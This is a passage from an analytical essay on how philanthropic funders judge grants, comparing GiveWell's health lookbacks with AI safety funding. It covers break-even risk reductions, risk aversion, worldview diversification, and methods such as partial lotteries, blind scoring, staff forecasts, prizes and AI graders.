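A trial measures how well a treatment worked in one place at one time. To estimate what a donation would achieve elsewhere, GiveWell has to assume that the treatment works about as well there, and it needs separate data on local death rates and on how many children would have got the treatment anyway. A mistake in any of these changes the estimate, even if the trial was excellent.

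### What GiveWell found when it looked back

GiveWell had long reviewed the charities it recommends, but it didn't formally evaluate its own past grants until 2025. Its "lookbacks", usually published two or three years after a grant, compare its predictions with its best estimate of what happened. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two grants in the table below, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) covers the other three.

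| Grant | Prediction | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, cash for vaccination in Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria ($5.5 million spent) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people would use them | About a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | About 25% fewer child deaths | About the same |
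| Results for Development, advice to Tanzania on pneumonia medicine | More clinics would stock the medicine | They did, but perhaps partly for other reasons |

The vaccination grant did better than expected mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40. The vitamin A grant did worse because fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had thought, and more were already getting supplements. Averting a death therefore cost about $2,150 through vaccination instead of $3,950, and about $12,200 through vitamin A instead of $2,500. Together the two grants averted somewhat more deaths than GiveWell had predicted, but two grants are too few to show whether its mistakes usually cancel out.

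The first lookback itself also contained an error, which made GiveWell's funding of New Incentives look roughly half as effective as it was. GiveWell found the error twelve days after publication, corrected the figures, and explained the mistake on the same page.

The water programme shows how a problem can stay hidden. Evidence Action had installed about as many dispensers as planned, and its own surveys suggested that many people were using them. Then a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya found much lower use. GiveWell paid an outside team to repeat the charity's survey in the same places, and concluded that the charity's surveyors had departed from their instructions, probably when choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. Three or four modest biases multiplied into a large one. For example, three errors that each inflate a figure by 44 percent together make it about three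 times the true value.

The DRC lookback comes closest to observing lives saved. Net campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after one. GiveWell found that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about a quarter. Interviewers also heard about fraud, nets turned into rafts, and distributors who favoured people they knew. GiveWell had allowed for such losses in its estimate.

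The Tanzanian grant was much harder to judge. The share of health facilities with the pneumonia drug amoxicillin rose from about 50 percent in 2017 to 90 percent in 2022, but the government already wanted this. Stocks of other medicines rose more slowly, which suggests that the advice helped. Policy grants in AI safety are hard to judge for the same reason, and they usually lack such a good comparison.

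These lookbacks amount to a track record because GiveWell wrote down a numerical prediction before each grant, later checked it with some data the charity hadn't collected, and published the disappointing results. Sempere had to judge the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants mostly by a personal sense of what people had expected. GiveWell has also checked the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of the 660 it made about its grants between 2021 and 2023.

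The record is still short, and GiveWell chose which grants to review. Except in the DRC, it mostly recalculated the number of deaths from better data on costs and coverage, without observing whether fewer people had died. The record is also less informative about GiveWell's current spending because, according to GiveWell (2026), 71 percent of the money it directed in 2025 went to programmes other than its Top Charities programmes, some of it to advice for governments.

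### The break-even point

At about $5,000 per life, $100 million saves 20,000 people. To save as many of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, a safety grant of the same size would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by 20,000 divided by eight billion, or 2.5 in a million. The $160 million grant to Resolution would have to reduce it by 4 in a million. The hopeful case in the earlier example, in which $160 million saved 8,000 lives in expectation, assumed a reduction of 1 in a million, a quarter of what is required.

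GiveWell's errors don't change the required risk reduction much. The safety grant would need to cut the risk by 5.8 in a million if saving a life cost $2,150, as in the vaccination lookback, or by 1 in a million if it cost $12,200, as in the vitamin A lookback.

A very large donor should probably assume a higher cost per life saved than the average, because the best opportunities run out. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants it estimated to be at least eight times as good as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to poor people. Its average grant was about 16 times as good, so a dollar at the threshold did about half as much good as the average dollar. If new money did only that much good, saving a life might cost $10,000, and the bar would fall to 1.25 in a million.

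Supporters of AI safety think this is a very low bar. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a grant clears the bar by removing 1/40,000 of that risk. If $10 billion of good work could lower the chance to 9 percent, each $100 million would lower it by 100 in a million on average, 40 times what the donor needs. A 2023 report by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares causes, cites an estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland. He used risk reductions that people in the field commonly assume and got a cost of $125 to $1,250 per present life saved. That would make safety work four to 40 times as cost-effective as health work at $5,000 per life. Even so, Lifland thought donors probably had to give some weight to future generations to put safety work ahead of other causes on these grounds.

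However, the supporters' case depends entirely on the assumed effect of the money. Someone who thinks $10 billion would lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point gets a reduction of 1 in a million for each $100 million, which is below the bar. Someone who thinks the work speeds up dangerous AI gets a negative estimate.

No record of outcomes could show whether a grant had reduced extinction risk from 10 percent to 9.99975 percent. For comparison, suppose 10 percent of children in an area would die without bed nets and 7.5 percent would die with them. A study of about 2,000 children in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting the reduction in extinction risk, researchers would need to observe about 226 billion worlds that received the grant and as many that didn't. We have only one world, and nobody would survive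 an extinction to evaluate the grant.

GiveWell's worst known error in predicting deaths averted was a factor of five, and it found the error within about four years. An estimate for an AI safety grant could be wrong by a factor of 100 and the error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Future people and attitudes to risk

The required reduction in extinction risk is smaller if the donor also cares about people who haven't been born. If extinction would prevent 80 billion future lives, each worth as much as a present one, a $100 million grant would need to cut the risk by only about 0.23 in a million. With the far larger populations that some longtermists have in mind, the required reduction is close to zero.

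Rethink Priorities was more cautious in its 2023 report. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed the population would stay near its current size. It compared 12 hypothetical scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk with malaria nets and work for farmed animals. The table shows five of the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities didn't judge implausible. The last column is for a donor who is mildly averse to wasting money or doing harm.

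| Use of the money | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Average cut in risk from $100 million | Healthy years gained per $1,000 | Score with mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 2 in a million | 13 | Worse than nothing |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 8 in a million | 88 | Worse than nothing |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 16 in a million | 188 | About 30 |
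| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 72 in a million | 844 | About 100 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 69 in a million | 806 | Worse than nothing |
| Malaria nets | | | | 19 | About 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, higher value on animals | | | | 1,132 | About 600 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, lower value on animals | | | | 73 | About 50 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, more than 40 times that of nets. But the project in scenario 9 will probably do nothing, and if it has an effect, there is a 45 percent chance that the effect is harmful. A mildly risk-averse donor would still prefer scenario 7 to nets, but would rather keep the money than fund scenario 9. This donor cares more about confidence that a grant will help than about the size of the possible success, which is nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's advice.

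Rethink Priorities assumed these scenarios rather than deriving them from the results of real grants. It acknowledged that some of its assumptions favour existential-risk work. In particular, it assumed that the work does good on average in every scenario, and that a project that backfires does no more damage than a successful one would have prevented.

Even moderate risk aversion can change which projects a donor should fund. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes a choice between certainly saving ten people and taking a chance on saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value would gamble if the chance of success were above 1 percent. In one of the report's models, someone who would gamble only at 3 percent or more should not fund any of the existential-risk projects the report considered. Many people would probably want better odds than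 that.

Another kind of cautious donor worries more about the world turning out terribly than about wasting money. This caution should favour preventing extinction, and Rethink Priorities wrote that it does. But in its published scores for a moderate level of this caution, scenario 7 scores only about six times as high as nets, compared with 44 times for a risk-neutral donor.

A donor may also distrust very small probabilities. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations between causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes one of the model's attitudes to risk, which discounts the best 2.5 percent of simulated outcomes and gives full weight to the rest. In the earlier example of a grant with a 1 percent chance of doing 20,000 units of good, the whole benefit lies within that 2.5 percent. If the donor gave it a tenth of its normal weight,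 the grant's value would fall from 200 units to 20, well below the 90 units from the proven programme. The 2.5 percent cutoff, which Rethink Priorities calls a judgement call, matters a great deal for hits-based giving.

Rare outcomes are hard to estimate by simulation, even for donors who want to count them fully. A reader of Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model noted that existential-risk work came out far ahead only with billions of simulated outcomes, while the default was 150,000. If the decisive outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, 86 percent of default-size runs will not include it. Rethink Priorities (2023) called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

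The newer model combines 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions rather than relying on one. Five of them, with 30 percent of the total weight, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. Others give some weight to effects beyond 500 years, and even a small weight on those effects can give existential-risk work an enormous score.

The model also discounts the value of work outside AI safety by 40 percent, because advanced AI might make that work pointless. Rethink Priorities chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. Applying the same discount to the break-even calculation would lower the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 in a million. Raising the discount to 90 percent moved little extra money to AI safety in the model, because attitudes to risk and limits on how much each fund could use well still limited AI safety's share.

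The largest share of the recommended budget went to animal welfare, rather than to AI safety or malaria. A commenter on the fund's launch put that share at 46 percent. Another complained that researchers with a background in animal welfare might have influenced the many subjective choices. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the assumptions were public and that critics should point to specific mistakes. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* that many similar allocations are probably just as defensible.

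### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving divides its money among several "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, rather than using a single standard to choose between global health and AI safety. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four. One gives priority to measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one to preventing global catastrophes, one to scientific and technological progress, and one to animals as well as people. The division depends on how credible Coefficient Giving finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula.

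Coefficient Giving's main reason is that more evidence can't settle some disagreements about values. Two people can agree on every fact about hens and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters. Coefficient Giving doubts that everything can be converted into a common unit, such as the value of saving a life today. It accepts that this view is controversial and that its giving won't achieve the most possible by any single standard.

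Coefficient Giving also has practical reasons to spread its money. The best opportunities in each cause run out, so a funder with a billion dollars a year may do more good by supporting several causes, even if it could compare them perfectly. Working in several areas makes it easier to change direction later. These reasons matter less to small donors, and Coefficient Giving thinks they can sensibly concentrate on one area.

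Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* explains that staff compare individual grants using rough estimates of the benefit to society per dollar. Coefficient Giving also sets a minimum expected return for grants. But these calculations don't determine how much goes to malaria and how much to AI.

Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its largest grant ever, funded jointly with GiveWell, provides $276 million for malaria nets in the DRC. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved with nets, that would save about 50,000 lives.

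In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva objected that the extra money for GiveWell would do more good over ten years in areas such as AI or biosecurity. Moskovitz had said that budgets were rising in every category in 2026, so AI safety didn't necessarily lose funding, but the extra money could still have gone to it.

If Coefficient Giving thought the next $100 million would do people alive today as much good in AI safety as in health, it would be implicitly assuming that the AI money cuts extinction risk by about 2.5 in a million. If it thought the reduction was 250 in a million, the AI money would save an expected two million people, and the health budget would be hard to defend on expected value alone. It could still defend that budget by giving real weight to a worldview that distrusts such estimates, as it does now. But without a published exchange rate between the two causes, outsiders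 can't tell how much of the split comes from doubts about the estimates and how much from disagreement about values.

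## Methods for judging alignment grants

Fifteen years after the HHMI study, nobody knows how much of its result came from HHMI's terms and how much from HHMI's choice of scientists. HHMI could have made the answer much clearer, because it had files on the people it turned down. Funders decide who gets money, when and on what terms, so they can set up fair comparisons before they spend anything. Outsiders who study the grants years later can't do this nearly as well, which is the best reason to spend some of an alignment budget on testing funding methods.

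Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, urged science funders to plan their evaluations from the start, because a grantee's later articles and students don't by themselves show what the grant added.

A test can be worth its cost even if it will probably find nothing useful. Suppose a funder gives $1 billion a year and spends $10 million on a test. If the test has a one-in-five chance of finding a way to make the funder's grants 10 percent more valuable, the expected gain is $20 million a year for as long as the funder uses the better method.

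Public agencies have been slow to test their funding policies. According to a Brookings essay (2023), NIH had never run any of its policies as an experiment. One NIH award for new investigators has paid for impressive projects, but nobody can convincingly show that those projects would not have been funded otherwise.

In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how research works) to test new initiatives and end those that fail. NSF also plans experiments on award length, proposal design, review methods and the speed of funding. The Institute for Progress's *Science agencies need metascience units* recommends that such offices start with their agencies' own records and with controlled trials, such as trials of grants that arrive in weeks instead of months.

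In *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, Azoulay (2023) proposed four experiments for NIH. In each, the agency would change one rule for a randomly chosen group of grantees or review panels and keep it unchanged for the rest.

| Change | Cost | Time to results | Work for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell grantees to leave preliminary data out of their renewal applications | Low | One grant cycle | Significant |
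| Extend grants by one to five years | High | One grant cycle | Low |
| Let reviewers spend extra votes on proposals they feel strongly about | Low | Immediate | Intermediate |
| Drop yearly progress reports | Low | One grant cycle | Fairly low |

Most of these practices would suit an alignment fund. The exception is dropping progress reports, because a safety funder needs some way to notice that a project is mainly making AI more capable. Many alignment grants last only a year or two, so a cycle would be shorter than at NIH.

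### How many grants a test needs

If each alignment grant has a 2 percent chance of becoming a great success, a fund that makes 50 grants has a 36 percent chance of having no great successes. It would need to make about 149 grants for a 95 percent chance of at least one.

Comparing two methods takes many more. If one method succeeds at a rate of *p*₁ and the other at *p*₂, with an average of *p*, the number of grants an evaluator needs under each method is roughly

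*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2 and 4 percent, the required number is about 1,140 grants under each method. The last column below shows how long a fund making 200 grants a year would take if it split them evenly between the two methods.

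| Success rates of the two methods | Grants needed under each | Years of grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 23 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 11 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 2 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 | 3 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 | Under 1 |

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made just over 200 grants in 2025. At that rate, even the largest funder in the field would need about a decade to learn that one method finds twice as many great successes as another, so evaluators have to judge methods by more common outcomes.

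### Outcomes that are common enough to count

Evaluators might judge an alignment grant by whether an independent team reproduces the result, an AI company uses the method in a released system, or a government institute adopts the test the grantee built. For technical work, the best outcome may be a lower failure rate on a test that the researchers never saw while developing their method.

These outcomes are useful only if they correlate with greater safety. Suppose 2 percent of 200 grants are great successes, and outsiders adopt the work from 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. They will adopt work from about 42 grants, of which about three will be great successes. An adopted project is therefore more likely to be a great success than the average grant (7.5 percent versus 2 percent), but more than nine in ten adopted projects are still ordinary.

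A funder can check in several ways whether the outcomes it counts are connected to safety. Before making any grants, it can ask alignment researchers who disagree with one another whether a given outcome would make a powerful system safer. If they can't agree, the funder should report that outcome separately instead of adding it to the total. It can also check whether companies still use the methods they adopted a few years ago and whether those methods still work on newer models. It should also count harmful outcomes, such as a company using safety research mainly to build a more capable product.

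The choice of measure can change who looks successful. In *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026) ranked researchers in Ireland by how many papers they had in the top 10 percent by citations. In the groups of grant winners they examined, the median winner had either no such papers or fewer than the median researcher in the ranking. They didn't conclude that the grant panels had chosen badly, because citations and quality differ. But a funder that chose its measure after seeing the results could make almost any programme look good, so it should choose beforehand.

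### Scoring past grants with the names hidden

A fund can learn from its past grants without waiting for new ones. An outsider can draw a random sample of them, and an assistant writes a short file on each in a standard format. The file covers the grant's aims, its cost, what it produced and who used the results, but leaves out the names of the grantee and the funder. The assistant mixes in files on similar work that other funders paid for. Several graders score every file independently, and nobody looks up who funded what until the scoring is done.

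Because the sample is random, this method shows how good a funder's typical grant is, and the other funders' work gives the graders a comparison. It can't show what would have happened without the money. But it would improve on Sempere's review, because several people would judge each grant without knowing whose work it was. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin note that research funders rarely have independent reviewers reassess individual projects after they finish.

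The graders should work separately because discussion doesn't reliably help. Wang describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than their members' average scores had before it. Another study, of 280 applications, found little benefit from using more than four reviewers, though it tested how well they predicted a funding board's decisions, not how the research turned out.

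Four graders still can't give a reliable verdict on a single grant. If any two graders' scores correlate at 0.24, as is typical for reviewers of UK research proposals, the average scores of two separate groups of four would correlate at about 0.56. Errors partly cancel out over a whole sample of grants, so the fund's average score is much more reliable than the ranking of its individual grants.

Judging 60 grants would take 960 hours and cost a modest $144,000 at $150 an hour, if each file took eight hours to prepare and four graders each spent two hours on it. The plan in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* allowed less time, 70 hours for 40 foundation grants, but technical research needs more care.

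Hiding names from graders works poorly in a small field, because they may recognise a paper from its first sentence. The evaluator can ask graders to guess who did the work, then check whether correct guesses go with higher scores. Grantees can also exaggerate how much people used their results, so the assistant should confirm a few of these claims with the supposed users. Secret research is harder to deal with, so the evaluator should report the success rate as a range, counting every secret project first as a failure and then as a success.

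A random sample can also miss the grants that matter most to a hits-based funder. If four of 200 grants are great successes, a sample of 60 has a 24 percent chance of containing none of them. The evaluator should therefore ask outsiders to nominate exceptional grants from the full list, and report those results separately so that they don't inflate the average.

### Following applicants who just missed

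A fund can also estimate what its money adds by comparing the applicants it narrowly funded with those it narrowly rejected. To do this, it needs to record how it ranked every applicant and then track both groups for several years.

Following up with unsuccessful applicants costs little, but it's easy to do badly because they have little reason to answer a funder's emails. Suppose 60 people just miss a grant, 30 of them reply, and ten of those have produced work that others use. The success rate among those who replied is 33 percent, but if everyone who didn't reply gave up, the rate for the whole group is 17 percent. An alignment fund could offer a small payment for answering questions and use public records to fill some of the remaining gaps.

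Staff can also spoil the comparison by funding a favoured applicant who scored below the cutoff. *Scientific Grant Funding* describes a study of an NIH fellowship for young researchers. Applicants whom administrators had funded despite weak scores later won less research money than applicants with good scores whom the administrators had passed over. Azoulay and Li concluded that funders should carefully record every such exception and track the results. These records would be especially valuable to a hits-based funder, because its exceptions are often the bold choices it is proudest of.

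### Drawing lots among borderline proposals

A partial lottery makes the funded and unfunded groups comparable. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), funders that use one typically draw lots, with equal odds, only among the proposals between the clear winners and the clear losers, much as Graves and colleagues suggested. Since luck alone decides which of these middle proposals get funded, a fund can follow both groups and attribute any difference beyond chance to the money.

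Some lotteries include the best proposals too. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have drawn lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. A fund that does this can pay for a weak proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. Wang cites a survey in which scientists disliked pure lotteries but accepted them once reviewers had screened the proposals.

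Fixed boundaries can also make small changes in scores matter too much. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* gives an example in which two proposals compete for one remaining grant, each with a 50 percent chance. If a slightly higher score brings a third proposal into the draw, its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the other two fall to the same level. The paper recommends letting the odds rise gradually with the score. Because the fund knows each proposal's odds, an evaluator can still compare winners with losers that had the same chance.

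The draw takes almost no resources, and it saves reviewers from arguing over proposals they can't separate. Its main drawback is that the fund gives up some of its staff's judgement, and a fund that has never tested that judgement doesn't know how much it is losing. Applicants might cheat by splitting one project into several applications, so the fund should allow one entry per team. Staff might move friends into the automatic group, so somebody outside the fund should hold the scores before the draw.

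Projects that lose the draw may still get money elsewhere. Suppose 33 percent of projects succeed with a grant and 20 percent without one, but a third of the losers find another funder. The losers' success rate rises to about 24 percent, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 13 points to less than nine. The smaller gap is the right figure for a donor who wants to know what this fund adds, but detecting it would take about 430 proposals in each group instead of 180.

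### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Staff at the largest AI safety funder already make forecasts as part of grantmaking. In each internal grant recommendation, they can include an event, a date and the probability that the event will happen by then. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported how these forecasts had turned out at the funder, then called Open Philanthropy.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, and couldn't assess another 115. The remaining 487, more than a third, were overdue. About half of all the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more.

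One question was whether scientists would run a trial that deliberately infected volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine. Others were whether an animal welfare group would help secure more than 20 new commitments to cage-free eggs, and whether a grantee would hire staff in at least two more European countries. Some forecasts were about the funder's own opinion, such as an 80 percent chance that it would want to renew a grant.

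Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning events they called 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time. They did worst when almost certain. Only slightly more than half of the events they called more than 90 percent likely happened, though they made just eight such forecasts.

Calibration alone isn't enough to choose between grants. A forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tosses will land heads. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50 percent, so its staff could tell likely events from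 unlikely ones, but not very well.

That may be because they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. For comparison, untrained volunteers in their first year of a large forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on different questions.

The result probably also makes staff look slightly better at forecasting than they are, because they chose the questions and usually scored their own answers. Prieto pointed out that they may have unintentionally picked easy events or resolved unclear cases in their own favour. The unscored forecasts could also differ from the scored ones. An outside scorer would fix some of this cheaply, and a fund could require at least one forecast per grant about something that neither the fund nor the grantee controls.

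Forecasts of great successes are much harder to evaluate. Suppose four of 200 grants will succeed, and one forecaster gives every grant a 2 percent chance. Another correctly gives 20 grants a 10 percent chance each and the other 180 about 1 percent. Knowing which grants have five times the average chance would be extremely useful. Yet the second forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0189, compared with 0.0196 for the first, and that difference is too small to detect from one year's results.

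Asking about the distant future doesn't help much either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. For others, it could be hard to find out what had happened.

### Eighteen proposals at three funding levels

A donor deciding on a grant needs to know how much the money would change the chance of success. In August 2026, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool tried to estimate this for 18 public funding proposals in AI safety. It used the tool to make three forecasts for each proposal, assuming that the donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it.

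The company wanted to judge every proposal by the same kind of outcome, so it asked whether a specific outsider would, by the end of 2028, publicly take an action that required real commitment and relied on the project's new work. It defined the outsider and the action for each proposal. For the campaign group ControlAI, the outsiders were members of parliament signing its statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, they were AI companies or government institutes that documented using those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations and social media attention didn't count. The company left out projects that the question didn't suit, such as community spaces.

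The table shows six of the 18. The last column divides the gain from full funding by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Outcome | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full amount | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators from G7 countries other than the US sign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp, a training programme | Safety organisations adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
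| Abram Demski's research on trust between AI agents | Two safety organisations adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
| Transluce | Two companies or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its research as a reason to act | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |

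The forecasts assume that other donors may step in if this one gives nothing. That partly explains why a grant adds so little to Timaeus's forecast chance of success, since it already has a reputation and other possible funders. Across all 18 proposals, the forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes with no grants from this donor and 8.5 with full funding. The full requests total $15.8 million, so each additional success would cost about $6 million.

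Asking whether a grant will lead to a particular outcome is more useful than asking whether the grantee will finish its report. But the outcomes aren't equally valuable, and the company warned against reading the list as a ranking. An AI company using a tool to examine its most capable model could matter far more than a legislator's signature. The system read an average of 39 web pages per proposal but didn't talk to any applicants, and it looked less closely at warning signs that didn't affect the chosen outcome.

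The gain from funding any single project is also nearly impossible to check, because each project will receive only one level of funding. Fully funding all 18 proposals should add only 2.6 successes, and even if none were funded, chance could easily move the number of successes by two in either direction. A fund could test such forecasts by awarding grants among the proposals by lottery. If the forecasts average a 33 percent chance of success with a grant and 20 percent without, about 33 percent of the winners and 20 percent of the losers should succeed. A smaller gap would mean that the forecasters had overestimated the effect of funding.

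### Paying for proven results

A funder can avoid predicting which projects will succeed by paying for results afterwards. It announces what it will reward, waits for someone to achieve it, and asks independent judges to confirm the result before it pays. Investors can cover the early costs in exchange for part of the reward. The funder pays mainly for success and doesn't have to manage the research.

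A prize has to be large if success is rare. If a project costs $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of working, an investor needs a prize of $50 million to break even on average, and more to make up for the delay and the risk that the judges will disagree. Someone without savings or investors can't take part. Such prizes would therefore suit problems with a clear test, such as detecting deliberately hidden behaviour in models the researchers have never seen. A vaguer prize for making AI safer would leave the judges with the same difficulties that grantmakers have now.

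Harm is a more serious problem for this method than for the others. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of a result worth $20 million, but also a 10 percent chance of doing $20 million of damage. The expected benefit and damage cancel out, so society's expected loss is the $1 million cost. An investor who collects the reward but doesn't pay for the damage has an expected reward of $2 million. A prize could therefore attract projects that a careful grantmaker would turn down. The funder can refuse to reward work that was dangerous to attempt, but it has to announce that rule at the beginning, and judges may find it hard to reject a project that happened to turn out well.

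Paying for results also doesn't show what would have happened without the prize, since a company may collect it for research it had already planned. Competitors will try to pass any test by the easiest route, so the judges should keep some of their tests secret and change them regularly.

### AI systems as forecasters and graders

AI forecasters have become good enough to use alongside people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. One system ranked above them on prediction-market questions, many of which concern one-off events.

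Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the AI systems weren't competing against people forecasting at the same time. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute had already acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts.

A live contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The choice of systems still matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four people each finished ahead of every individual system.

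These contests are easier than forecasting grants in one important respect, because ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no entrant had clearly beaten that price after accounting for the number of entrants. An alignment proposal has no such price, and far fewer people have studied it.

A fund should test an AI forecaster on new grants and wait for the results. The results of old grants are already available, but the system may have read about them in training or may find them online. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that this kind of leak makes tests on past questions unreliable.

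AI systems can also grade proposals. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues ran six small and medium-sized models on 2,267 UK applications in social science, engineering and physical science. The best model's average scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the funding panel's. Given two proposals, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57 to 61 percent of the time.

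The model's scores correlated weakly with individual reviewers' scores (0.19), but the reviewers' scores correlated only slightly better with each other (0.24). Panel members agreed with each other much more. The models received only part of each application and had to run on secure offline computers for confidentiality, which ruled out the strongest systems, so current models might do better. Thelwall and colleagues compared the models with people's opinions, not with how the research turned out.

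*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on published benchmarks, and they matched or beat much larger general models. But it covered only natural language processing, where benchmarks can show which idea did better, and few alignment questions have such a benchmark.

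An alignment fund could use AI to prepare files on past grants, give an extra score and flag cases where that score differs sharply from those of human reviewers. The fund shouldn't let one model decide, because applicants would soon learn to write for it, and the companies that make the strongest models have an interest in which safety research gets money. Using models from several companies, and checking whether each favours research that suits its maker, would reduce the problem.

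Human judges remain the sensible starting point, and they don't all have to be alignment researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. A fund could consult both, especially when its own experts are friends of the applicants.

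### Evaluators who depend on the funder

Nearly everyone qualified to judge an alignment grant has received money from one of a few funders or might seek it. An evaluator who concludes that Coefficient Giving chooses grants badly may be criticising a future employer. The Long-Term Future Fund planned outside reviews of its training grants and expected the reviewers to come from the wider effective altruism community, because people there would understand the work better.

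*Scientific Grant Funding* describes research finding that NIH reviewers favoured applications in their own fields but were also much better at judging them. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave a fund with graders who can't follow the research. The fund could instead combine a few insiders with technically capable people from other fields, publish their connections, and check whether the two groups give different scores.

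The evaluator's contract matters as much as the choice of evaluator. A fund could pay for several years of evaluation in advance, let the evaluator draw the sample, and promise to correct only factual errors before publication. Better still, a different donor could pay. Conflicts of interest are common in this kind of work. For example, one of the two research councils whose applications were used in the UK study of AI graders also paid for the study. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the study reported weak correlations that a funder hoping to save money might not have welcomed.

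Funders also choose which of their results to publicise. Berger wrote that he had struggled for years to describe Coefficient Giving's track record concisely, until his team compiled a short list of its biggest wins for the organisation's change of name. The list includes global health grants that Berger credits with saving more than 100,000 lives. These may all be real achievements, but a donor can't work out a success rate from them. An independent evaluator could estimate one with access to the full list of grants.

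### A design for 200 grants a year

A hypothetical fund gives $100 million a year in 200 grants and receives 800 serious applications. Three grantmakers score each application separately, and an outside evaluator stores the scores before anyone discusses them. The fund pays for 140 proposals outright, rejects 540, and draws 60 winners at random from the remaining 120.

Each year, up to 20 of the 140 grants can go to proposals that scored poorly but that one grantmaker badly wants to fund. The grantmaker must first write down why. After three years, the fund could have 60 of these grants to compare with the rest, enough to notice if individual grantmakers are much better or much worse than the average score at picking work that others adopt.

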